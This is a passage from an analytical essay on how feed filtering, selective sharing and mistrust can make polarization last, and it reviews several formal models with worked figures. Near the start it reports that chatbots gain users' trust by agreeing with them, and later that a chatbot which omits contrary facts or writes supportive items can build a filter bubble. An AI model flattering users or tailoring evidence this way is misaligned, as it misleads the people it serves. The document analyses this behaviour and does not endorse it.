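Suppose a user has credence 0.8 in a claim. She thinks a source is equally likely to be well informed (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). Her credence that the source is well informed rises from 0.5 to 0.60 if it affirms the claim, and falls to 0.34 if it denies the claim. Gentzkow and Shapiro use this effect to explain why news firms slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs, even though the slant can leave everyone in the market worse off. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would gain trust by agreeing with its users. Batista and Griffiths cite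 experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated them as less biased.

Recommendations that stay close to users' opinions don't have to drive users apart, though. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, model users whose opinions run from −1 to 1. Each user averages her neighbours' opinions with a recommendation, which influences her less the farther it is from her current opinion. The system's operator wants to move everyone's opinion to 1, and can either send everyone the same recommendation or choose one for each user.

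In Grünter and colleagues' formula, with the sensitivity from their main illustration, a recommendation of 0.9 moves a user at 0 up by only 0.04 before averaging, while a recommendation of 0.35 moves her up by 0.21. If everyone starts at 0 and always receives a recommendation of 0.9, the group's opinions level off at about 0.05. If the operator instead keeps each recommendation a little ahead of the user's current opinion, everyone reaches 1 from any starting point.

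This model has no true answer, and nobody in it gathers evidence. It does show that tailoring can bring people's views together if the operator sets the same target for everyone, but a system that aims only to please each user has no common target.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways a community can shut out relevant voices. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear those voices, perhaps by accident. In an *echo chamber*, people have learned to distrust those voices, though they may hear them often.

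Nguyen imagines someone whose social network consists entirely of professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable, and they keep her informed about opera and ballet, but if she relies only on them, she could miss what is happening in rap, or that her country is sliding into fascism. Nobody has taught her to distrust other sources, so she can escape the bubble just by coming across what she has missed.

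Nguyen's account of echo chambers draws on a study of American conservative media by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella (2008). The radio host Rush Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media, which gave his followers a reason to dismiss its reports before they heard them. Exposure to outside sources then doesn't help much, and it can backfire, because if a leader has predicted that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, every denial makes the leader look more reliable. The anti-updating agents in the 2018 model also move away from what outsiders report, though no one has told them what outsiders will say.

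A feed that withholds contrary items creates an epistemic bubble. Nguyen lists algorithmic filtering as a cause of bubbles, and finds it especially worrying because each user has a different filter and can't see how it works. Users who don't know how much their feed leaves out will find it hard to correct for the missing items.

A chatbot that leaves out contrary facts also creates a bubble, and adds what Nguyen calls *bootstrapped corroboration*, in which people choose sources because the sources agree with them, then count that agreement as independent support. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to someone who reads through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes more confident in the headline with each copy. Ten agreeing replies from one chatbot are likewise closer to one source repeated ten times than to ten independent sources.

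Either system could also help build an echo chamber, where a user hears the other side but has reasons not to believe it. A feed might show her many posts from the other side, but only with mocking comments, and a chatbot might tell her that the other side's experts are corrupt.

The 2018 model resembles an echo chamber. Bouwknegt points out in *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* that its agents can't be in a bubble, because they all see all the evidence. But the model differs from Nguyen's echo chambers, where a shared set of beliefs discredits outsiders. Nguyen also thinks someone usually sets these up deliberately to gain or keep power, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's doubters have no leader and no theory about the believers. In *Understanding epistemic bubbles and echo chambers*, Bouwknegt (2025) calls the doubters' mistrust a mild version of Nguyen's mechanism and concludes that echo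 chambers can arise without anyone intending them.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Several studies have found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, and some researchers have concluded that neither bubbles nor echo chambers exist. Nguyen objects that data on exposure can only count against bubbles, because a person in an echo chamber can read the other side's newspaper every day and believe none of it.

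*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that exposure always helps, even for people who were never taught to distrust outsiders. People in its model never learn the truth about the issues they read about. They judge each source by how well it matches their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe is unbiased.

If a person's hunches are only weakly correlated with the truth, even a small bias in them can badly distort her trust in sources. Suppose her hunches have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with her party's line, which is unrelated to the truth. Her hunches will then have a correlation of 0.1 with a perfectly accurate source and 0.05 with a source that only repeats the party line. Because she assumes that her hunches are unbiased, she concludes that the party's source is half as accurate as the perfect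 one, even though its claims are unrelated to the truth.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that people can disagree about as much when they see diverse sources as when they see only sources on their own side. If this is right, some of the disagreement among a platform's users would exist even without tailoring.

### How strong does a filter have to be?

This simple model is only an illustration of how much filtering it takes to mislead someone. In each period, one item of evidence about a claim comes up. It points to the truth with probability q, the *signal quality*, and to the falsehood with probability 1 − q. The system shows the user every item that supports her current view and withholds each contrary item with probability s, the *filter strength*. If she is undecided, it shows her every item.

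The user is naive, meaning she assumes that what she sees is a fair sample. A user who knew about the filter could allow for it. She applies Bayes' rule, so every item she sees moves her log-odds by the same amount in one direction or the other. When the system withholds an item, it shows her something unrelated instead, and her belief stays the same.

Suppose she leans the wrong way. An item that points to the truth comes up with probability q and gets past the filter with probability 1 − s. A misleading item comes up with probability 1 − q and always gets through. Her average movement toward the truth in each period, counted in items, is therefore:

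**q(1 − s) − (1 − q)**

This is negative, so that she drifts further from the truth, when:

**s > (2q − 1)/q**

For example, suppose q is 0.6 and 100 items come up, of which 60 point to the truth. With s = 0.5, a user who leans the wrong way throughout sees about 30 of those 60 and all 40 of the misleading ones. The ten extra misleading items lower her credence in the truth from 0.3 to less than 0.01. A user who starts at 0.7 and stays on the right side sees all 60 items that point to the truth and about 20 misleading ones, and becomes almost certain of the truth. Without the filter, both users would end up above 0.99.

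The threshold rises quickly with the quality of the evidence:

| Signal quality q | Filter strength above which a wrong-leaning user drifts further from the truth | Share of undecided users who end up certain of the falsehood when s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1% |

Filtering is much more dangerous on questions where individual studies often mislead. On those questions, a system can keep a user mistaken by hiding one in five of the contrary items, whereas it would have to hide nearly all of them if the evidence were clear.

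Below the threshold, every user eventually reaches the truth, so any split is temporary, but the filter can make it last much longer. With q = 0.6 and no filter, a user who is four items on the wrong side, at a credence of about 0.16, takes 20 periods on average to return to 0.5. With s = 0.3, just under the threshold, she takes 200.

Above the threshold, a user who leans the wrong way may still see enough true items to cross to the correct side, where the filter hides misleading items instead. For users who begin undecided, the standard mathematics of random walks gives the probability of ending up certain of the falsehood as q − (2q − 1)/s. With q = 0.6 and s = 0.5, this is 20%. The other 80% become certain of the truth, and neither group will change its mind while the filter runs, so the filter produces stable polarization without any mistrust.

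Even a weak filter can keep someone who leans the wrong way from changing sides if each item is very weak evidence. Suppose q is 0.51 and the system hides only a fifth of the contrary items. A user who starts at 0.3 must see 22 more true items than false ones to change sides, and the chance that she ever does is less than 2%.

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, analysed a closely related model of confirmation bias. The person in their model receives all the evidence but sometimes unknowingly misreads contrary evidence as support for her current view. In the notation used here, a false belief can become permanent once the probability of misreading exceeds 1 − 1/(2q), which is half the filter's threshold.

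The threshold is half as high because withholding an item only removes a step toward the truth, whereas misreading it also adds a step toward the falsehood. With q = 0.6, if people misread half of the contrary items, 34% of those who start undecided end up certain of the falsehood, compared with 20% if a filter hides half of those items. For people who start one item on the wrong side, at 0.4, the figures are 72% and 40%.

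Rabin and Schrag's threshold also applies to a system that replaces contrary items with supportive ones. If the naive user counts each replacement as new evidence, the effect on her belief is the same as if she had misread the original. At q = 0.6, the system then has to replace only 17% of contrary items, compared with 33% if it only hides them. A feed can do this as long as it has enough supportive posts. A chatbot can write them as needed, so it may need to suppress less contrary evidence than a feed to have the same effect.

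Filtering is also weaker than confirmation bias in that it affects only the evidence that passes through the system. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a person's bias affects how she interprets evidence from any source. The illustration leaves out what the user learns elsewhere, including from direct experience.

### When mistrust takes over from the filter

In the filter model, the split between users fades once the filter is removed. With q = 0.6, a user whose credence has fallen to 0.08 needs about 30 unfiltered items on average to return to 0.5. This fits Nguyen's view that epistemic bubbles are fragile. The split could outlast the filter if users mistrust the unfiltered items.

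Imagine two people with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 that B is better, and a mistrust multiplier of 2. The person at 0.6 tries B ten times and reports six successes, which is B's average. This raises the other person's credence to 0.52, so she begins trying B herself. They are likely to end up agreeing.

Suppose that before they compare results, each uses a feed that filters in favour of what they already think, which moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. They are now 0.8 apart, and 0.8 × 2 is 1.6, well past the point where they stop influencing each other. If someone then removes the filter, the sceptic sees everything the believer reports but ignores all of it, and the distance between them keeps growing.

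The mistrust doesn't have to be that strong. With m = 1.2, the sceptic still listens a little at first, but an average batch of ten trials raises her belief by less than 0.01 and the believer's to 0.95. They are then too far apart for her to learn anything more from the believer.

The filter won't always push them that far apart. With q = 0.6 and s = 0.9, a user who starts at 0.4 has an 85% chance of falling below 0.1 before she returns to 0.5. With s = 0.5, the chance is only 30%. In a larger group, a sceptic might also learn from people with intermediate views. But a strong filter that acts on everyone pushes them all toward certainty one way or the other, so few such people may remain after a while.

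This scenario is an inference from the models, not an observed result. Bouwknegt describes a simulation by Hahn and colleagues (2024) with a similar sequence, but with chance in place of the filter. All the agents start undecided and trust each other equally. Some see more misleading evidence early on, begin to trust neighbours who have reached the same false conclusion, and end up in an echo chamber. In another simulation Bouwknegt discusses, by Madsen and colleagues (2018), mistrust comes first. Agents stop listening to people whose opinions are too far from their own and look for others who are closer. This puts them in a bubble, which makes them more confident. Bouwknegt cautions that models like these explain only how something could happen, and that finding out whether it does takes empirical work.

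The scenario assumes that trust falls to zero once opinions are far enough apart, which experiments haven't established, and that the sceptic gets her new evidence from people whose opinions she can see. If she read the same results in a database without knowing who had collected them, she couldn't discount them because of the collectors' opinions, and she would recover as she does in the filter model. But if both assumptions hold, researchers could switch off a filter, find that users disagree as much as before, and wrongly conclude that the filter had done no harm.

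## Do simulated recommender systems produce a lasting split?

What a feed shows one user also affects the people who learn from her, so researchers have simulated recommender systems together with the networks they operate in. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022) added algorithms that suggest whom to follow, like Facebook's "People You May Know", to the Bala and Goyal model. They repeated the simulations with an opinion-averaging model, which has no true answer and in which opinions run from 0 to 1. An agent who hears an opinion less than 0.2 from her own moves a fifth of the way toward it, and she ignores opinions farther away.

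### Algorithms that suggest whom to follow

Each network had 400 agents and about 5,500 links, so the average agent followed about 14 others. At every step, each agent had two interactions. Usually the agent heard from someone it already followed, but sometimes the algorithm suggested a new contact. If the agent accepted, it heard from the new contact and dropped one of its old ones at random, to reflect people's limited attention. The algorithm stopped after about 2,200 recommendations, and the agents continued without it for roughly the second half of the run.

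Three of the four algorithms use only the pattern of links. The Jaccard algorithm favours strangers whom many of the agent's contacts already follow. Personalized PageRank traces random chains of links outward from the agent and suggests the people these chains reach most often. SALSA, which Twitter used for its "Who to Follow" feature, uses such chains to find the accounts closest to the agent, then suggests people whom those accounts follow. The fourth, an idealized algorithm, ignores links and favours people whose opinions are similar to the agent's.

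Cinus and colleagues used two measures, each with a maximum of 1. The *neighbour correlation index* is the correlation between agents' opinions and the average opinion of the agents they follow, so a high value indicates echo chambers. The *random walk controversy score* divides the agents into two groups at an opinion of 0.5 and measures how rarely someone following links at random would cross from one group to the other.

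The researchers varied how often agents started with their community's opinion and how separate the communities were. For each setting, they ran 500 simulations with each algorithm and compared the results with runs that started from the same networks but used no algorithm. This comparison is necessary because like-minded clusters can also form without any algorithm. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) describes a simulation in which such clusters form even though the agents don't prefer like-minded company.

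Personalized PageRank changed the two measures by these amounts on average:

| Starting network | Neighbour correlation, Bala–Goyal | Neighbour correlation, averaging | Controversy score, Bala–Goyal | Controversy score, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinions, mixed communities | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Shared opinions, separate communities | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Independent opinions, mixed communities | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
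| Independent opinions, separate communities | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

All four algorithms strengthened echo chambers when most links already joined like-minded people but the communities were still mixed. In networks that were already divided, the effect was small. PageRank and SALSA could weaken echo chambers there because they suggest people from farther away in the network. PageRank and SALSA generally raised the controversy score, while the Jaccard algorithm slightly lowered it in most networks.

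An increase of 0.02 in a correlation is tiny. The choice of whom to unfollow had a much larger effect. The increase in the table's first entry was 0.02 when agents dropped contacts at random and 0.42 when they tended to drop the contacts they disagreed with most.

#### Would the agents have agreed eventually?

These algorithms choose which peers an agent hears from, not which evidence those peers report. In the Bala–Goyal version, the peers still report honestly, so steering a sceptic toward other sceptics only slows her learning.

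Cinus and colleagues also limited the number of recommendations so that the network wouldn't split into disconnected parts. As long as a chain of links leads from every agent to every other, Bala and Goyal's agreement result rules out a permanent split. But following is one-way, so a group of sceptics who followed only each other would never receive results from B, even if believers followed the sceptics. Their false belief would last as long as they kept following only each other.

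The simulations were too short to show which beliefs would last. B succeeded 50.5% of the time and each report covered 15 trials, so an average report contained 0.15 more successes than failures. Each success adds 0.02 to an agent's log-odds and each failure subtracts the same amount, so an average report adds 0.003. An agent had about 200 interactions in a run. Even if all of them were with agents using B, average results would raise a sceptic's belief from 0.3 to only 0.44.

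Neither the neighbour correlation nor the controversy score measures how far apart people's beliefs are. If one community held credences around 0.98 and another around 0.99, the neighbour correlation could be almost perfect even though everyone believed the truth. The controversy score counts people with credences of 0.49 and 0.51 as being on opposite sides.

*Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* (Belkin and Madsen, 2025) simulated users under three algorithm designs and found that personalized recommendations increased polarization even among rational Bayesians. The effect was small but statistically significant. In a simulation, statistical significance is weak evidence that an effect matters, because researchers can make a very small effect significant by running the program more times. The conference proceedings contain only an abstract, which doesn't quantify the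 effect or indicate whether the agents would eventually have agreed.

#### Does variety help?

Belkin and Madsen also gave users a preference for novelty, which had no significant effect on polarization. They conclude that interventions aimed at personalization bubbles are ineffective.

Cinus and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they changed the algorithm instead of the users. Replacing even a small share of PageRank's suggestions with other people reversed the increase in both measures. Suggesting people with opposing opinions worked best, though the researchers doubt that real users would follow such suggestions. Part of the improvement is automatic, because an agent who starts following people she disagrees with immediately lowers the neighbour correlation, even if nobody changes their mind.

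### Algorithms that choose content

In *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013) analysed mathematically how people respond to each other and to recommended items. They began with repeated averaging, in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of her own and her friends' opinions, and proved that it never increases total disagreement between friends, even if people have mostly like-minded friends.

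They then added biased assimilation, which Lord, Ross and Lepper described as the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's views easily and examine opposing evidence critically. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and a bias parameter b sets how much extra weight people give to support for the side they already favour. People just average opinions when b is 0, but when b is 1, someone at 0.8 gives support for her own side four times as much weight as support for the other.

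In one example, two equally large groups start with opinions of 0.51 and 0.49, and members have four friends in their own group for every friend in the other. If b is below 0.4, everyone ends at 0.5. If b is 0.5, the groups move to about 0.87 and 0.13 and stay there. If b is 1 or more, they move to 1 and 0. The split is stable, but in the model neither opinion is true or false, and nobody gathers evidence.

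Dandekar and colleagues imagine readers who own red and blue books, which stand for opposing views. A reader's opinion is the share of her books that are red. An unbiased reader accepts recommendations of both colours equally often. A biased reader whose books are 60% red accepts 60% of the red books an algorithm recommends and 40% of the blue ones.

One of their algorithms, SimpleSALSA, takes a short random walk from the reader to one of her books, then to another owner of that book, and recommends one of that owner's books. If readers' red shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reader whose books are 60% red gets a red recommendation about 53% of the time. Her collection would become more balanced if she accepted both colours equally often. But if she is biased, about 63% of the books she accepts are red, so she becomes more extreme.

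SimplePPR repeats the same walk many times and recommends the book it reaches most often. Red books come up slightly more often than blue ones, so the top recommendation is always red, which makes even an unbiased reader more extreme. Always picking the best match instead of sampling from the same possibilities can therefore turn a slight preference into one-sided recommendations.

Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only a reader's next step, holding everyone else's books fixed. They left the long run, in which all readers' collections change, to future work. If the same algorithm kept recommending only red books to one unbiased reader and only blue books to another, the two readers would end up at opposite extremes, but the analysis doesn't establish that this would happen in a whole population.

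#### When the links divide before the opinions do

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) followed the process for longer in *Segregation Before Polarization*. They simulated 500 agents with opinions from −1 to 1, each following about 15 others. Agents averaged the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignored the rest. They could also unfollow someone they disagreed with and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they agreed with.

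When the system recommended posts by people with many shared contacts, opinions typically split before the network did. When it recommended the posts closest to each user's opinion, the order tended to reverse. Users became isolated sooner, but opinions split later and the division was eventually more intense. If real feeds work this way, a short field experiment could show little change in users' opinions even while a split was developing.

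Reposting created more connections but also strengthened echo chambers, because it amplified small differences of opinion that would otherwise have stayed unimportant.

Some of Zhao and colleagues' simulations ended in consensus and others in a split. Once two camps' opinions are more than 0.45 apart, posts from one no longer affect the other, so the split can last forever if nobody remains in between. The same kind of cutoff makes polarization stable in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, but there it leads agents to ignore evidence, whereas the agents in Zhao and colleagues' simulations have only opinions.

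#### When opposing views repel people

A feed that hides opposing views can also reduce polarization, if those views push people away. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) compares three kinds of platform whose users become more extreme when they see opposed opinions. Opinions run from −1 to 1, so their variance is at most 1, which it reaches when half the users are at each extreme. The results come from 24 runs:

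| Platform | Variance of opinions |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.98 |
| Favours controversy | 0.89 |
| Favours similar opinions | 0.66 |

On the neutral platform, half of every feed was far enough from the user's view to repel her. The platform that favoured similar opinions hid most of that content, and opinions moved apart slowly. In a version where people only moved toward the opinions they saw, favouring similar opinions was harmful instead, because it preserved moderate differences that might otherwise have disappeared.

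The neutral platform reached nearly maximal polarization with no correlation between the opinions of connected users. On the other two platforms, users were connected almost entirely to people who agreed with them. Measures of network structure can therefore misrank platforms by how divided their users' opinions are.

How much this matters for real feeds depends on how often people respond to opposing views by moving further away from them. Kuhn and Lao found that people seldom move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, so the neutral platform's result looks like an extreme case.

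#### When everyone sees the same thing

Content that reaches everyone seems to counteract polarization. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated users whose engagement shapes their recommendations, which then shape their opinions. Whether the users polarized depended on how their opinions were initially distributed, and viral content was effective at countering polarization. Grünter and colleagues conjecture that if people influence each other enough, they can't remain in lasting disagreement when everyone receives the same recommendation.

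*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the opposite policy, in which the system matches each user's existing stance. This leads to a stable, polarized population, and the paper suggests adding some random recommendations. None of these three models includes a true answer that evidence could reveal.

### Platforms in models with a true answer

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius's *A Model of Online Misinformation* (2024) models users who share articles about a question with a true answer, such as which candidate is better qualified. Users start with different degrees of belief about the answer and use Bayes' rule to judge whether an article is truthful. They can share it, ignore it or publicly dislike it. They benefit when others pass on what they share, but lose some reputation when others dislike it. The platform decides who sees whose articles so as to maximize engagement.

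Suppose that truthful articles support the correct side 80% of the time and misleading ones only 20% of the time. One user has credence 0.9 in a claim and another has 0.1, and both see an article that supports it. The probability each gives to the article's being truthful depends on how reliable articles from that source usually are:

| Share of the source's articles that are truthful | User with credence 0.9 | User with credence 0.1 |
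|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Both users would probably share the article from the reliable source, so the platform gains by letting it circulate widely. The doubter would probably dislike the article from the unreliable source. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in that case the platform does best by creating a filter bubble, where the article circulates only among people inclined to believe it. The more polarized users already are, the more likely the platform is to do this.

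Their result shows why a platform might filter, but not whether filtering makes a split permanent. The initial division between users is an assumption of the model, and users judge a single article without gathering further evidence. If filtering also made users more divided, the division and the filtering could reinforce each other, but testing this would require a model that runs over many articles.

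*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models many users and news items in sequence. The truth is a point on a scale, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user has a private estimate of the truth, and each news item contains its own estimate. Users prefer to click on items on their own side and near the top of the ranking. They like or share only items close to their own estimate, and users with extreme estimates like or share more often.

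In Germano and colleagues' model, a platform ranks items by popularity. If it counts only clicks, the items people click on cluster around the truth. Giving more weight to likes and shares moves extreme items up the ranking, where everyone is more likely to click on them, so the average clicked item is farther from the truth. They call this "crowding out the truth".

Personalization, which gives more weight in the ranking to the behaviour of users on the same side, has a different effect. It leads the two sides to click on items that are farther apart, but the clicked items' average distance from the truth doesn't change, because personalization only affects which side sees an item. Germano and colleagues measure polarization by what people click on, so the gap in clicks could exist without a lasting gap in belief.

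The models differ in the features that matter most for stable polarization:

| Model | Can beliefs be true or false? | Do agents gather evidence? | Is the split stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinus and colleagues, Bala–Goyal version | Yes | Yes, by trying B | No, if evidence can still reach everyone |
| Cinus and colleagues, averaging version | No | No | It can be, if camps are more than 0.2 apart |
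| Dandekar and colleagues, two groups | No | No | Yes, if bias is strong enough |
| Dandekar and colleagues, book recommendations | No | No | Unknown, the analysis covers one step |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | It can be, if camps are more than 0.45 apart |
| *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* | No | No | Opinions stay divided, or keep moving apart if opposing views repel |
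| Acemoglu and colleagues | Yes | No, they judge one article | Not modelled |
| Germano and colleagues | Yes | They choose news items to click on | Not modelled, the measure is of clicks |

When simulated agents ignore opinions far from their own, the split can persist after the recommender is removed, just as mistrust can preserve a split that a filter started. But the unbiased reader in Dandekar and colleagues' model becomes more extreme only because SimplePPR keeps recommending books of one colour. If she were given equal numbers of red and blue books, she would gradually return to the middle.

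## Do users who know that evidence is selected still end up split?

The filter in the earlier model misleads a user only because she assumes that what she sees is a fair sample. An *informed user* accounts for the selection. Suppose she knows that one item of evidence comes up in every period, and that the system replaces it with something unrelated only when it contradicts her current view. Whenever she sees something unrelated, she can infer that the system has hidden a contrary item. She doesn't need to read that item, because every item in the model has the same weight and she already knows which side it supported.

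This follows from Bayes' rule. If she leans the wrong way, the filter hides the items that point to the truth. The probability of a gap is q × s if the claim she doubts is true and (1 − q) × s if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is q/(1 − q), the same as if she had seen the item. The filter strength s cancels out, so she doesn't need to know it.

In the earlier example with q = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the naive user counted 30 items for the truth and 40 against it. An informed user also counts the 30 gaps as evidence for the truth. Her count is then 60 for and 40 against, and her belief in the truth ends up above 0.99.

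Economists who study disclosure call a similar process *unravelling*. Suppose diners know that every restaurant has a hygiene grade. Restaurants with an A post it, so diners assume that a restaurant with no posted grade has a B or worse. Restaurants with a B then gain by posting theirs, and so on until only those with the worst grade don't post it. In practice, most restaurants don't post their grades unless they have to.

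### When a gap could mean there was no news

Unravelling can fail if some restaurants have no grade yet, because a missing sign may then mean only that the restaurant hasn't been graded. Likewise, a user who sees nothing about a drug this week may not know whether the system hid a study or nobody published one.

The less often items come up, the less a gap means. The table assumes that q is 0.6 and that the filter hides every contrary item:

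| Chance that an item comes up in a period | Weight of a gap, measured in contrary items |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.05 |

An informed user still learns the truth, because the gaps are frequent. Suppose items come up half the time and she leans the wrong way. She then sees a misleading item in 20% of periods and a gap in the other 80%. Each gap is about 0.33 times as strong as an item and points toward the truth, so gaps contribute 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.26 items per period. This outweighs the 0.20 items per period that mislead her. She learns a little under two-thirds as fast as she would without the filter.

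However, she now has to know how often items come up. If she thinks they come up 40% of the time when the true rate is 50%, each gap counts for slightly less than 0.25, the misleading items outweigh the gaps, and she drifts toward the falsehood. With weaker evidence, a smaller error is enough to mislead her. At q = 0.51, an estimate of 48% is too low.

### Friends who share only one side

*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) shows how this mistake can split a society. In its model, agents want to know which of two states, A or B, is true. In each period, each agent receives a signal of her own with probability γ, and that signal matches the truth with probability q. She can then share it with her friends. "Normal" friends share every signal, while "dogmatic" friends share only signals for A or only signals for B. Nobody can invent or alter a signal, and everyone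 knows which friends are dogmatic.

Bowen and colleagues call an agent's set of friends her echo chamber. In Nguyen's terms it is closer to an epistemic bubble.

Selective sharing alone doesn't split these agents. If an agent knows γ, she interprets each friend's silence correctly. Her belief after one round equals her prior on average, and in the long run she learns the truth, however one-sided her friends are.

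Bowen and colleagues therefore add a misperception. Each agent thinks her friends receive signals with probability γ̂, which is lower than the true probability γ. When a dogmatic friend says nothing, the agent is too ready to assume that the friend had no news. Otherwise she uses Bayes' rule correctly.

The long-run result depends on a quality threshold, q*. Let d₁ be the number of dogmatic friends on the side that has more of them, d₂ the number on the other side, and n the number of normal friends. Let z be the weight of a silence, calculated as in the table above but from the agent's own estimate γ̂. The threshold is the value of q that satisfies:

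**q* = ½ + (d₁ − d₂) × (γ − (2 − γ)z) / (2γ × [2(1 + n) + (d₁ + d₂)(1 + z)])**

If q is below q*, the agent becomes certain of whatever most of her dogmatic friends favour, true or not. If q is above q*, she becomes certain of the truth. An agent with equally many dogmatic friends on each side always learns the truth eventually.

When γ̂ equals γ, the threshold falls to ½, so any informative evidence is good enough. These are the thresholds for three sets of friends when γ is 0.95:

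| Friends | Agent thinks friends have news 90% as often as they do | Agent ignores silence altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 4 normal, 6 dogmatic on one side and 4 on the other | 0.506 | 0.55 |
| 4 normal, 9 dogmatic on one side and 1 on the other | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| 1 dogmatic, no others | 0.523 | 0.67 |

A small misperception can be enough because it pushes the agent slightly toward her friends' side every round, and if the evidence is poor, the push toward the truth is even smaller. But a small misperception is enough only when the evidence is very poor. In the first column, signals that are right 53% of the time lead all three agents to the truth unless the misperception is large.

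#### Why more information can make it worse

More rounds of evidence don't correct the mistake, because it recurs in every round. An agent's belief is slightly off on average after one round, and the errors add up over enough rounds until she is certain of something false.

More friends can also make things worse. An agent's own signals are the only ones sure to be unselected, and they count for less as she hears from more people. If she ignores silence, the threshold is 0.67 with one dogmatic friend, 0.80 with three on the same side, and 0.92 with ten. Bowen and colleagues prove that the threshold always rises when the number of friends of every kind grows in the same proportion. It falls if the number of normal friends grows sufficiently faster than the imbalance among the dogmatic ones.

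Better evidence can also increase polarization, by leading more people to the truth. Suppose 90 people in a society of 100 are certain of the falsehood. If better evidence convinces 40 of them of the truth, the split goes from 90–10 to 50–50, which is the maximum on Bowen and colleagues' measure. Further improvement would reduce polarization.

Agents can also be too suspicious. If γ̂ is higher than γ, they infer too much from silence, and when evidence is poor, they become certain of the opposite of what most of their dogmatic friends favour. So besides knowing that someone is selecting their evidence, users need a fairly accurate idea of how much is missing.

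### Climate opinion in the United States

Bowen and colleagues apply the model to Gallup surveys that asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun. In 1997, 46% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans said they had. By 2021 the figures were 82% and 29%.

Bowen and colleagues simulated 10,000 Democrats and 10,000 Republicans over 50 periods of about half a year each. Everyone started with a credence of 0.5 and had the mix of friends in the first row of the table, with most of their dogmatic friends on their own party's side. Everyone also slightly underestimated how often their friends had news, putting it at 90% of the true rate. Bowen and colleagues then counted how many people had a credence above 0.5.

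The two parties' beliefs diverged, with Democrats moving toward the truth faster than Republicans moved away from it. To represent the growth of social media around 2011, Bowen and colleagues quadrupled everyone's number of friends halfway through the simulation. The share of Democrats with beliefs above 0.5 then reached 80%, close to the survey figure, while the Republican share fell only to about 40%.

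This is weak evidence that selective sharing caused the real split. Bowen and colleagues chose the size of the echo chambers and the quality of the evidence after seeing which simulations best matched the surveys. With their settings, each signal is right only about 50.4% of the time. If the signals had been right 51% of the time, both parties would have learned the truth. Bowen and colleagues suggest that campaigns funded by fossil-fuel interests lowered the quality of what people heard, which is plausible. With a larger misperception or more one-sided friends, the parties could stay split even if the signals were more accurate, and the experiments on selection described below suggest that many people's misperception is larger.

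#### News aggregators

Bowen and colleagues propose that news aggregators could reduce polarization by summarizing several signals at once. For example, an aggregator might report only which side got more of the last three signals. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the summary is right 64.8% of the time. It contains less information than the three signals together, but its higher quality can bring it above the threshold.

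For the agent in the last row of the table who ignores silence, summaries of three signals would fall just short of the 0.67 threshold, but summaries of five, which are right 68% of the time, would pass it. In the climate exercise, summaries of three would be just enough if they arrived as regularly as single signals did. The remedy works only if the aggregator counts both sides fairly, since one that tailored its summaries would have the same effect as another dogmatic friend.

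### From friends to feeds

Bowen and colleagues consider other mistakes that agents could make. An agent might know how often friends get news but misjudge how often they pass on each kind, take some dogmatic friends for normal ones, or overestimate the quality of the signals. They prove that any one of these mistakes can split beliefs if the evidence is poor enough and the agents' friends are suitably unbalanced.

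Their argument about platforms is based on the first of these mistakes. Like a dogmatic friend, a news-feed algorithm may be more likely to share some kinds of news than others. Because these algorithms are complex and opaque, most people probably misjudge those probabilities.

The argument only partly supports extending the result from peers to platforms. It gives good reason to think that a user can misjudge an algorithm as easily as a friend, but Bowen and colleagues don't model the algorithm. The dogmatic friends in their model also favour the same side whatever the agent believes, whereas a feed that tailors evidence changes sides when the user does.

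The filter model can fill this gap. Let q be 0.6, let items come up in half of all periods, and let the filter hide 90% of contrary items. The users know that their feed hides contrary items, but they think it hides only a third of them, so they give each gap a weight of 0.14 when it should be 0.31. Over 100 periods, this is what they count on average:

| | User who leans the wrong way | User who leans the right way |
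|---|---|---|
| Items seen that point to the truth | 3 | 30 |
| Misleading items seen | 20 | 2 |
| Gaps, and what they add up to | 77, worth 11 items for the truth | 68, worth 10 items against it |
| Net movement | 6 items away from the truth | 18 items toward the truth |

The split is stable even though everyone knows the feed is one-sided. The first user would instead move about 7 items toward the truth if they estimated the filter accurately.

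#### A feed that is always full

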